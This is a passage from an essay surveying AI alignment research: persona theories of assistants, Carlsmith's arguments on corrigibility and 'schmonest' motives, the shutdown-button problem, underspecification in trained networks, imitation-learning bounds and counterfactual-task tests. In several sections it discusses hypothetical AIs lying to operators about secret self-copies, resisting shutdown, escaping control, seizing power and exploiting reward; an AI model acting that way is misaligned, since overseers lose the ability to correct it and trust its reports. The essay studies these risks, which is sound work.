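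One experiment counts against the simplest operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if tails. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model gave heads and tails nearly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

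### Whether the character survives hard training

Pachocki thinks training on very hard goals can undermine approaches such as the persona selection model. In such training, reasoning that excuses a forbidden shortcut can receive more reward than reasoning that rules it out, which could gradually weaken the selected character. He suspects something like this happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. People also rationalize breaking rules, so the resulting character might still be humanlike. The objection therefore bears more directly on whether the character stays safe than on whether it stays humanlike.

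Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They expect the Assistant character to explain most of an assistant's behavior as long as post-training mainly draws on abilities the model already has. Much more post-training, they say, could allow goals that belong to no character. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch show that reward can produce capable agents without any human model. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory had not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

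*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply to Anthropic's post, accepts the theory for current models but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI) because human text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate. It adds that training on programming and math problems is nothing like how people's values develop as they grow up. One commenter answered that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. Another expected that traits strengthened earlier in training would persist, and suggested aiming instead for AIs of roughly human ability that could be trusted to do safety research.

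Adrià Garriga-Alonso defends a similar plan in *Will we get alignment by default with Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a debate from November 2025. He thinks models such as Claude Opus 3 are good "to their core" and that each generation can help align the next. His opponent replies that there may be only one chance to get alignment right. Even with more chances, the plan works only if the models' good character survives every round of training, including those that make the next model more capable.

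## The view that safe behavior does not need humanlike generalization

Pessimists like Yudkowsky and the optimists who answer them disagree about whether models will generalize as people do, but both tend to assume that safety largely depends on it. In an essay from November 2025, Carlsmith disputes that assumption. He finds it plausible that current training gives models strange motives, but he doesn't think disaster follows from that alone. (Carlsmith now works on Claude's values at Anthropic, though he wrote the essay before he started there.)

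He uses "humanlike motives" to mean motives built from human concepts, whatever they aim at. An AI that wanted only paperclips, in the ordinary sense of the word, would have humanlike motives and could still be dangerous. An AI with alien motives has concepts that match ours in training but differ from ours in some other situations. The question is how far the concepts can diverge before the AI becomes dangerous.

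### Ruling the future or following instructions

Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if people could safely let it optimize the whole future even if it accepted no correction. Carlsmith grants that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, because optimizing hard leads to extreme outcomes, where slightly different values can favor very different worlds. For example, two people might agree about which of the towns they know are pleasant but want quite different things from a town designed from scratch.

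But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign. By the usual arguments, even one with perfect values would take over the world, since it could do more good in charge. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and never go "rogue," for example by resisting shutdown, escaping their developers' control or seizing power. Researchers often call such an AI corrigible. Its motives must apply to actions rather than outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week. In the same way, a corrigible AI wouldn't disable its off switch, even to finish its task.

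Such an AI can safely make errors that would be fatal in a sovereign. Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. On those inputs, its strange motives must still lead it to follow instructions or do something else that isn't catastrophic. An AI that responds to an unfamiliar request with nonsense hasn't generalized as a person would, but it remains under human control. The requirement also covers only the dangerous inputs that the AI will really meet, which excludes most hypothetical ones.

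### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith imagines two AIs that differ in one motive. The first cares about honesty, which helps keep it from seizing power when a lie would make that possible. The second cares about "schmonesty," which led to the same honest behavior throughout training and testing, without pretense, but differs from honesty in certain other cases. Carlsmith asks whether the second AI is safe if the first one is.

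An AI could behave safely without generalizing the way humans do. For example, Bob and Sally may both care about honesty but disagree about some outlandish hypothetical cases. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, their disagreement makes you a little less sure of Bob, but it isn't a reason to expect him to lie.

The answer depends on how the two concepts differ, which the example leaves open. Suppose that honesty forbids deceiving people, while schmonesty forbids saying anything that someone could show to be false. If evaluators checked every statement in training, the two motives would have looked the same. Later, the schmonest AI might decline to forecast next year's rainfall because the forecast could turn out wrong, which makes it less useful but no less safe. It might falsely tell a poet that it loved a poem, since nobody could show otherwise, which would do little harm. More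 dangerously, it might falsely tell its operators that it has not copied itself, if only it can read the logs that would show otherwise.

Schmonesty is safe only if the AI never meets a case like the last one, or if something else stops it there, such as another motive or a limit on what it can do. The number of disagreements with honesty matters much less. A motive that differs from honesty in thousands of harmless cases is safer than one that differs only about secret copies. This is a good answer to the argument that an AI's motives will lead to catastrophe because they are imperfect. But it leaves open how common the dangerous disagreements are, and the example gives some reason for worry, because evaluators can't train an AI on cases they can't check, and a lie is most likely to succeed in those same cases.

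### The comparison with image classifiers

Image classifiers often work well on new photographs, even though they evidently don't sort pictures as people do. A change too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Carlsmith suggests that picking an action that fits some instructions may not be very different from picking out a picture of a cat, provided that the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't deceiving anyone, though he says he is no expert on the evidence about classifiers.

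Some of that evidence supports him. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blurred or grainy pictures are no longer novel to models trained on images from across the web. So they invented stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small unrelated photographs, and compared vision models with 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people. This shows that classifiers can do well on pictures quite unlike the ones they learned from. It doesn't show that they sort pictures as people do, because a model and a person with equal accuracy could still make different mistakes.

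The comparison looks worse when researchers search for disagreements. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took pairs of classifiers trained to resist the invisible changes and searched for images that the two would confidently label differently, for instance as a lion and a golden retriever. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for images from a set of 1,008.

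Each of the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people about half the time. The design nearly guarantees this on average, because whichever label a person chooses, exactly one of the two classifiers chose it too. The result for 17 classifiers not used in the search is more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these classifiers got only a little more than halfway from chance to the human level.

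A classifier can do well on strange pictures and still label pictures differently from people when those pictures were found by searching for such disagreements. Whether an AI with strange motives is safe may depend on which kind of input it receives.

### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Developers can show a classifier thousands of new photographs and count its mistakes. They can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world and see what happens. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith divides the resulting problem into four steps:

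1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no real chance of going rogue, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking its good behavior on those inputs.
3. Study how AIs generalize from some safe inputs to others, until you can be justifiably confident that this one will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

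Strange motives could cause trouble at step 2, which Carlsmith considers the hardest, by giving the AI a reason to deceive its developers. Schmonesty is a problem at step 3, where an AI that has behaved well without deception faces a new kind of choice.

To show that this can be easy, he imagines developers who never get to test their AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The AI always has access to a button that would give it more computing power and help with almost any task, and the developers train it to leave the button alone. To predict whether it will press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan, they can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test the AI on each group. If it leaves the button alone every time, they have little reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans. They don't need to know whether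 it leaves the button alone for a reason that a person would have.

A real chance at power may differ from the cases developers can test. More power could tempt an AI more, as it does people, and a wider range of options could show that the AI's refusals were shallow. New kinds of reflection could also change its ethics, which is one reason Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), wants AIs to reason about philosophy in a humanlike way. Carlsmith isn't sure there is any principled way to rule out such surprises in advance.

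Developers partly control how novel the dangerous inputs are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, because it will be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this by making an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then training and testing it at its new level before giving it any. They could also keep checking a small random sample of its real work, so that the unchecked tasks would look just like the checked ones. This would help a great deal with the Dolphins fans but less with the secret copies, because a random check is useful only if the checker can tell when the AI is lying.

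### Prediction and reliability

Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI harder to predict. If we knew that an AI applied the concept of honesty as people do, we could use what we know about people to guess how it would behave in untested cases. If it applied schmonesty instead, we would have to rely on tests and on whatever researchers can learn by looking inside the model. Likeness to humans is therefore valuable evidence at step 3, where developers can't run the test they most need, though this doesn't make it necessary for safety. The evidence is imperfect, because we also couldn't be sure how a person would behave if given the power to take over the world.

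He also says that an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs will face a million dangerous inputs, with the same independent chance of failure on each. A failure rate of one in 1,000, which would be excellent for a classifier, would lead to about 1,000 failures. A 99% chance of no failures would require a rate of about one in 100 million.

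Part of the answer is that many failures wouldn't be catastrophic, and if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the rest to help contain them. That works if failures are scattered, but copies of the same model would share their schmonesty, so an input that made one copy fail would probably do the same to any other copy that received it. The classifier comparison therefore shows that a system with unhumanlike concepts can generalize well, but not that it would be reliable enough to trust with an opportunity to gain power.

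### When the system searches for the gaps

A classifier labels whatever pictures people give it, but an AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years will compare many plans and choose the best. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 involves a dangerous deception that schmonesty allows and honesty forbids. An AI that picked a plan at random would almost never choose one of these. An AI that considered 50,000 varied plans would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, and would probably choose it if deception paid well. So a thorough search may often select plans on which honesty and schmonesty differ, even if such plans are rare overall.

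Carlsmith replies that recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph is easier than producing the most catlike image possible, because the second task pushes the concept to its limit. Honest people mostly use honesty to rule out dishonest options, then choose among the rest on other grounds. They don't look for the most honest act available. Even the most schmonest act possible need not involve taking over the world.

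This reply works well for an AI that tries to be as schmonest as possible. But the moneymaking AI is trying to make money, and its best plans have to pass through schmonesty as a filter. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that small differences are a problem when a concept has to be exactly right to restrain some other goal. He has more hope for a broader motive, such as following instructions. An AI with that motive would pursue money only because it was instructed to, so if the motive broke down on a strange input, the pursuit of money might break down too. The AI would then be useless, which is much better than being dangerous. But the motive might break down unevenly, so that the AI kept trying to make money while understanding "don't deceive anyone" in the schmonest way.

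Perfectly human honesty wouldn't be enough to stop an AI from gaining power. If the AI has many routes to power, it can take one that doesn't involve lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, and Carlsmith notes that it applies even to an AI with ideal human virtues.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is more fundamental. In passages from their book's online supplement, collected in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), they argue that training would produce only "brittle proxies" for corrigibility, and that an AI able to think its way around engineering obstacles could get around safeguards in the same way. Their example is a button that switches an AI from one goal to another, such as from doing its work to shutting down. An AI that cares only about its work will try to keep people from pressing the button. If the designers make it care about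 whichever goal is active, it will try to activate the one that is easier to satisfy, even if that means frightening people into pressing the button. The designers can make the two goals equally attractive, but the AI's next setback at work will make shutting down look better. Mathematicians at several workshops failed to find a good solution.

Carlsmith thinks this research has focused too much on agents that maximize one consistent score over time, which an agent with a rule about its present actions doesn't do. Either way, the button would cause the same problem for an AI whose goals were perfectly human. So the example is evidence that corrigibility is hard to achieve, but only weak evidence about whether corrigibility requires humanlike generalization.

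A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives a better reason to think that similarity to humans matters. The commenter argues that people stick to their rules largely because they care about what sort of person they are, and the brain rewards them for thinking well of themselves. Developers mostly reward an AI for results, so its rules might remain superficial constraints on a planner that works against them. If that is right, a safe AI wouldn't need our exact concept of honesty, but it might need something like whatever makes people stick to their rules.

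The argument is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, while people still limit what those AIs can do. Such an AI has fewer routes to power, so even a thorough search is less likely to find one that its motives allow. Carlsmith mainly has these AIs in mind. He considers it extremely dangerous to trust a superintelligence with alien motives, and he hopes that these AIs will be safe enough to help with alignment research and that this research will find an alternative.

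## How far imitation data settles what a model does on new inputs

Honesty and schmonesty agree throughout training and differ later, and much simpler rules can do the same. Suppose a shop trains a model on a clerk's refund decisions. In the log, every customer who came back within 30 days had a receipt, and every customer who came back later had lost it, so a rule based on the date and a rule based on the receipt could both fit every decision.

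| Days since purchase | Receipt | Clerk's decision | Rule 1: refund if there is a receipt | Rule 2: refund within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 70 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 45 | Yes | Not in the log | Refund | Refuse |

Both rules match the clerk on every logged case, and would still match if the log held a million more cases like these. They give different results for a customer who arrives on day 45 with a receipt. Nobody could work out from the log what the clerk would decide.

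A single logged case of this kind would settle the choice between the two rules, but it wouldn't rule out a third, "refund if there is a receipt, unless the item cost more than $500," if nobody had ever returned anything that expensive. However long the log gets, some other rule will always fit the logged cases and give a different answer in a case that isn't in the log.

### Green, grue and inductive bias

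The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after that date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

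Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, because its definition mentions a date, only if you start with the words "green" and "blue." The word "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they build a learner that prefers rules with shorter programs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) points out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that there is no clear standard for choosing one.

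Data alone doesn't determine which rule a learner adopts, so the result also depends on the learner's inductive bias. People evidently share a good deal of this bias, since those who have seen only green emeralds all expect the next one to be green. A model trained on human text learns from what people concluded in the cases they wrote about, but how it extends those conclusions to other cases depends on its own bias, which comes from its design and training method. Optimists argue that pretraining may give a model humanlike concepts that guide its later learning. That would help, but we would still need to know which rules pretraining itself produced.

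Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several things a successful text predictor might be: a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that chooses which person to simulate, or a deceptive agent that wants power. They write that if we know only that developers trained a model to predict, its behavior on novel inputs could be anything. They still think it is plausible that today's language models are straightforward predictors of the world, partly because prediction is a simple goal. That is an argument about inductive bias, and some such argument is necessary because good predictions on familiar text are compatible with every item on the list.

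The problem can also arise when the learner already has the right kind of model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of forecasting an epidemic with a standard model. From early case counts, forecasters can estimate only how fast infections are growing, which is the rate at which each infected person infects others minus the rate at which people recover. Suppose that in one outbreak each person infects 0.5 others a day for 4 days, and in another 0.3 a day for 20 days. The early growth rate is 0.25 in both (0.5 − 1/4 and 0.3 − 1/20), so either pair of values could fit the early counts perfectly. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak, and about 53% at the peak of the second.

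### A hundred copies of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed that chance can determine which rule a network learns. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

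On new sentence pairs of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer about 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

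Later work suggests that the copies had learned different rules, rather than the same rule with varying success. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the copies that used grammar and those that ignored word order lie in separate "basins," regions of possible settings in which a network fits its training data well.

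Some failures hardly varied between copies. Given "The senators were helped by the managers," the copies almost always concluded that the senators helped the managers, and the best of them got only 4% of such pairs right. So when many training runs agree, they may just share a bias that people lack. McCoy and colleagues contrast their models with children, who arrive at much the same grammar even though each child hears different sentences.

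D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image recognition, medicine and other language tasks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

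D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on gender is closer to the question of human likeness, because it concerns a habit that models can pick up from people. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and, from each version, trained 20 models to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking," and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Two models could therefore agree with people equally well on the familiar task while relying on gender to very different degrees.

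### Larger models and more varied data

These experiments give mixed evidence on whether this spread shrinks as models grow and their data become more varied. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image tests with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. The standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.8 on pixelated photographs, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on photographs with very low contrast. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 51% of a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions, while two copies of BiT disagreed on about 25%. Some of this big improvement may have occurred because all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network and the ResNet copies didn't.

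A larger network can also vary more between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one language task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one, even though the test data resembled the training data.

All these networks are tiny next to current language models, and each learned one narrow task in its final training, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much two training runs of a current model would differ. We can still expect more varied training data to help, because each new kind of example eliminates the rules that get it wrong, as moving the coin in a few levels did for the agent that ran right. McCoy and colleagues recommend either broader training data or networks with stronger inductive biases.

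But examples only eliminate rules that don't fit at least one of them. Developers can easily add sentences in which the doctor and the lawyer swap places, but they can't easily add real chances to seize power.

### Errors that create new inputs

An imitator's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, even if its task stays the same. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. A small error takes the car toward the edge of the road, where the view is unlike anything in the recordings. The car is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further off course, a problem researchers call compounding error.

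Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and let $e$ be the imitator's error rate per step in the situations that the expert meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{expected extra cost} \le eT^2$$

For example, with an error rate of 0.001 and a run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. In the worst case, an early error adds a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. If errors did not affect later steps, each would add a cost of at most 1, and the expected extra cost would be at most 0.1.

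The same group proposed a remedy: train the imitator on the situations its own actions lead to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the imitator take control while the expert recorded the right action at each point. They added these records to the training data and repeated the process. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one error can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterward. If an expert could always recover at a cost of 2, the extra cost in the example would be about 0.2. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost could again reach 10.

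Language models have a version of this problem because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. The problem may be less severe for them than for the car, since human text contains plenty of mistakes and corrections, and a model's input after an error might still resemble its training data.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation can do much better than the older analysis suggested if it trains on negative log-likelihood, as language models do. Their bound is

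$$\text{extra cost} \le \frac{8R\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $N$ is the number of rules the learner can choose from, $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 possible rules, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.85 for a run of 100 steps. For 200 steps it doubles to 1.7, whereas the older analysis would multiply it by four.

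The improvement comes from comparing whole runs rather than single steps. Until the imitator and the expert first disagree, they face the same situations. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so an imitator that disagrees with the expert in few of the expert's recorded runs will also disagree with it in few of the runs the imitator controls. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitators do worse relative to the expert. Results on text generation were similar, though less clear-cut.

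The bound assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's rule, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for every step. Language models meet the third condition, but the first two are doubtful for human text. People continue the same sentence in different ways, and Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert varies like this, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the run's length. They also show that fewer are needed when errors are easy to recover from. On the second condition, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that a model of limited capacity may be unable to represent everything on the internet.

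Imitation errors can be worse when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs cases in which an error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at each step, up to a limit. Over 98 steps, that growth multiplies the error by about 380. A language model chooses from a fixed list of word fragments, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

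All of this work assumes that the imitator faces the same kind of task as the expert did. We could learn a lot from Foster's bound about a model that continues familiar conversations for a long time, but nothing about how it would treat the first customer with a receipt on day 45 if no demonstration included one.

### Why an imitator might have to ask

One response to Goodman's puzzle is to build a learner that keeps every rule that fits the data and gives simpler rules more weight. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that more data would never remove all of this learner's uncertainty. For each rule that might describe the human it imitates, another rule makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then different ones, much as "grue" matches "green" until the date. Until that event happens, no observation can favor either rule.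 If the second rule takes 10 more bits of code to write, its weight stays at 1/1,024 of the first one's, whether the learner has seen a thousand decisions or a trillion. More experience leaves fewer events that have never happened, but the simple ones run out extremely slowly.

A weight of one in a thousand matters little if the learner only imitates. It matters more if developers then train the model to earn rewards and penalize it for straying from what the imitator would do, which is a common way to train language models. The twin's new behavior could be "get as much reward as possible," which takes little code to describe. Because the imitator already gives this behavior some probability, an agent that adopts it completely incurs only a modest penalty, here about 10 bits over its lifetime. In theory, the agent could wait for something new to happen and then act in a way no human demonstrator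 would have.

Real networks aren't ideal learners of this kind, and it is uncertain how much they share the preference for short programs. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent for reward while keeping its behavior close to that of the open model Mixtral, and the agent did exploit Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

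Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's earlier paper offers a way out, at least in theory. Their imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the human. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and acts with that probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the human to choose:

$$P(\text{act } a) = \min_{m} P_m(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{m} P_m(a)$$

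Suppose one model says the clerk would refund a certain customer 90% of the time, and another says 60%. The imitator would refund with probability 60%, refuse with probability 10% and ask the clerk with probability 30%. If its models are the two rules in the table, it would decide the familiar cases without asking. On day 45, one rule gives no chance of a refusal and the other gives no chance of a refund, so the imitator would always ask, and the clerk's answer would supply the missing data. An imitator that had to decide for itself would be guessing, and more records of familiar cases wouldn't make its guess more likely to be right.

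If the true description of the human is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. From this, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda derive two main guarantees. First, the imitator asks the human for help less and less often over time, though it may never stop. Second, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the human always in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The second guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance or reset the environment after a mistake.

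The guarantees are numerically weak. In a simulation, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With equal starting weights, this limit is roughly $10^{50}$ in the simulation, so it can't explain why the imitator needed so little help.

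The theorems also require an exact description of the human to be among the imitator's models, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic in many settings. The programmers must also set the cutoff for considering a model well below the true description's initial weight, which they don't know. Even in the ideal case, the imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates.

### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

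In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof of a broader claim, that no practical method could learn to respond as people do in every situation just by observing them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues give what they call a strongly simplified summary in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). According to their summary, finding a model that responds like people to all possible inputs is computationally intractable, meaning the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer. Developers trained language models in a reasonable time, so those models can't have solved the problem, and there must be inputs on which they don't respond as people would.

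The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and responses that the system learns from. A problem that is intractable in general may not be hard in the cases that arise in practice. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of towns, but software has found it for real maps with thousands of towns. Human behavior may likewise have structure that makes it easier to learn than an arbitrary pattern. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "humanlike" precisely and account for the inductive biases of the particular learning system.

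This seems to me a good reply to the claim that learning humanlike behavior is impossible in practice, though it doesn't show that such learning is easy. Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that a model and people differ on some inputs, not how common those inputs are or whether anyone will ever meet one. The health department with the new vaccine would still not know whether its question was one of them.

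Schröder and colleagues make a more specific prediction. Because a language model receives everything as a sequence of word fragments, they expect it to generalize to inputs with similar wording, and not necessarily to inputs with similar meaning. The argument is incomplete, because networks can learn to represent differently worded inputs in similar ways, as word embeddings do for single words. But the prediction can be tested by changing a few words of a familiar question so that its meaning changes a lot, and checking whether the model's answer changes as much as people's answers do.

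## Altered versions of familiar puzzles and tests

Researchers test whether a model has learned a method or only remembers answers by taking a task it does well and changing the details it could have memorized, while keeping the required reasoning the same. Such an altered task is also called a counterfactual task. The model should do about as well as before if it has learned the general method, and much worse if it relies on memory.

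A lower score by itself shows only that the change made the task harder for the model. To learn whether the model generalizes as people do, researchers have to give people both versions too and compare the two drops:

$$\text{extra drop} = (M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{altered}}) - (P_{\text{familiar}} - P_{\text{altered}})$$

Here $M$ is the model's accuracy and $P$ is people's. If a model falls from 90% to 60% and people fall from 90% to 65%, the model's extra drop is only 5 points, and people share most of its decline. Many of the best-known experiments did not test people.

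### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers, which they changed to base nine. In base nine, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, you first add 5 and 7, which makes one nine with 3 left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83. Someone who recalled the everyday answer would write 82.

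Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got all of 1,000 sums right in base ten but only 23.4% in base nine. Asking it to think step by step raised its base-nine accuracy to 38.6%. It seemed to understand the instructions, because it was right 90% of the time when asked which number follows a given base-nine number. With 16 worked sums as examples, it reached 88.4% on base-nine addition.

GPT-4 did much better in base eight (82.3%) and base sixteen (63.0%) than in base nine or base eleven (38.4%), although nine and eleven are closer to ten. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so there is more text about them. The scores therefore tracked how common a base is more than how close it is to ten. None of these bases is completely new to a model, unlike a newly invented game.

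Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when knights and bishops swapped starting squares, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy at predicting what short programs print fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programming language numbered list items from one instead of zero. GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM-2 also did worse on most altered tasks. But models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models combine some general skill with a good deal of recall.

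"Reasoning or Reciting?" did not test people. It suggests that people in a hurry would probably also do worse, but could adapt if they had enough time to reason and check their work. That seems likely, and most of us would get some base-nine sums wrong on a first attempt. So GPT-4's drop in accuracy on base-nine addition is good evidence that it had not fully learned addition as a general method, but weaker evidence about how far it differed from people.

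*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the idea to school word problems. It turned questions from a popular benchmark into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Changing only the numbers lowered every model's score. Adding a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis someone picked, for example, the added remark was that five of them were smaller than average. This paper also didn't compare the models with people on the same problems.

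Later training methods did not remove such gaps, at least in small models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by rewarding correct answers scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on questions with counterfactual rules. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The leading models are far larger, so these results are weak evidence about them.

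### Why a score might drop

Models may make these mistakes because they have memorized answers. If so, the mistakes should often be correct answers to the original question, such as 82 for the sum above. *MatheMagic* (2025) looked for this pattern by changing the rules of arithmetic and counting how often models still gave the ordinary answer. Even the stronger models, such as Qwen 32B, did so more often than expected by chance. Less capable models kept doing it after seeing many examples of the new rules.

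A model may instead lack one small skill that only the altered version requires. Someone who understands chess well might misjudge openings because they keep forgetting where the knights now start. Researchers can check for this by testing that skill separately, as Wu and colleagues did when they asked for the next number.

Alternatively, the model may share an expectation with people. Many people accept the argument "All birds have wings. Robins have wings. So robins are birds" because the conclusion is true, though it doesn't follow. If you replace "birds" with "planes," the mistake is obvious. GPT-4 showed something similar in Wu and colleagues' logic task, where its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. All four models also did better when the right answer matched whether the conclusion was true in the real world. A drop like this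 could make a model more humanlike, since people also do worse when content conflicts with what they expect, but we would need people's scores on the same problems to know whether it does.

### Stories about what other people know

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In one standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She reads the label but can't see inside. She should believe the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

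*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed such stories so that the usual answer no longer made sense. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it contained chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket.

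The model answered at least one question wrong on each of Ullman's eight alterations, but got others right. After the story with the transparent bag, it rated a love of popcorn as the more likely reason for Sam's delight. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, apparently because of an accidental double space in the story, which would be unlikely to change a person's answer.

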